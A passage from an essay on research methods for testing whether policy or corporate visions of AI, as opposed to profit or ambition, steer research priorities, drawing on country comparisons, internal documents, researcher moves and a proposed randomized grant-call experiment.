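Comparing countries would help if researchers measured spending before and after a government adopted a vision. Suppose the share of AI grants going to health rises from 10% to 18% in a country whose government starts promoting AI in medicine, and from 10% to 15% in a similar country whose government doesn't. The extra three percentage points are an estimate of the vision's effect if the two shares would otherwise have risen equally. That is a big assumption, because hospital suppliers might have lobbied for both the vision and the grants. Governments also copy one another's strategies so quickly that it could be hard to find a country without the vision.

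Dated internal documents can show what happened before a decision. They can also show why someone didn't do a piece of research, which publication counts can't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect data on children using Meta's virtual-reality headsets. Meta has said that any deletions of data were meant to protect children's privacy.

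The most useful evidence from an AI laboratory would be two rankings of its possible projects, one from before its leaders adopted a vision and one from after. If the order changed while the sales forecasts and test results stayed the same, the vision would be a plausible cause. But if Beckert is right about calculations, neither a spreadsheet nor a stirring speech would prove whether profit or a vision determined the choice, since people could have written either one to justify it after it was made.

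Sacrifices can also be evidence that people are motivated by more than money and ambition. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Refusing went against her immediate career interest, so ambition is a poor explanation of what she did. For a company, years of spending on unprofitable research would be similar evidence. Such choices show that somebody had a strong conviction, but not that other people shared it, and some people make sacrifices to build a reputation over the long term.

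Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change after the move. This would help separate a company's influence on researchers from its choice of whom to hire. If their topics had already changed two years before the move, the company probably hired people whose work suited it.

The most direct test would be an experiment. A research council could send a randomly chosen half of its eligible applicants a call that opens with a vision of national leadership in AI, and send the other half the same call, with the same money and rules, but without the vision. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in talent and ambition between the groups. If the applicants who received the vision proposed less work on hospital wards, the vision would have changed what people wanted to study.

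Applicants might treat the vision as a hint about what reviewers like, in which case the effect would come from ambition. The council could reduce this problem by telling everyone that it will choose the winners by lottery from all technically sound proposals, which leaves little to gain from pleasing reviewers. It would still learn only about the effect of one paragraph in one call, on people who had heard the same vision many times elsewhere. It would also need to check two years later how the winners had spent their time, since a researcher who promised a year on the wards might have spent only six weeks there.
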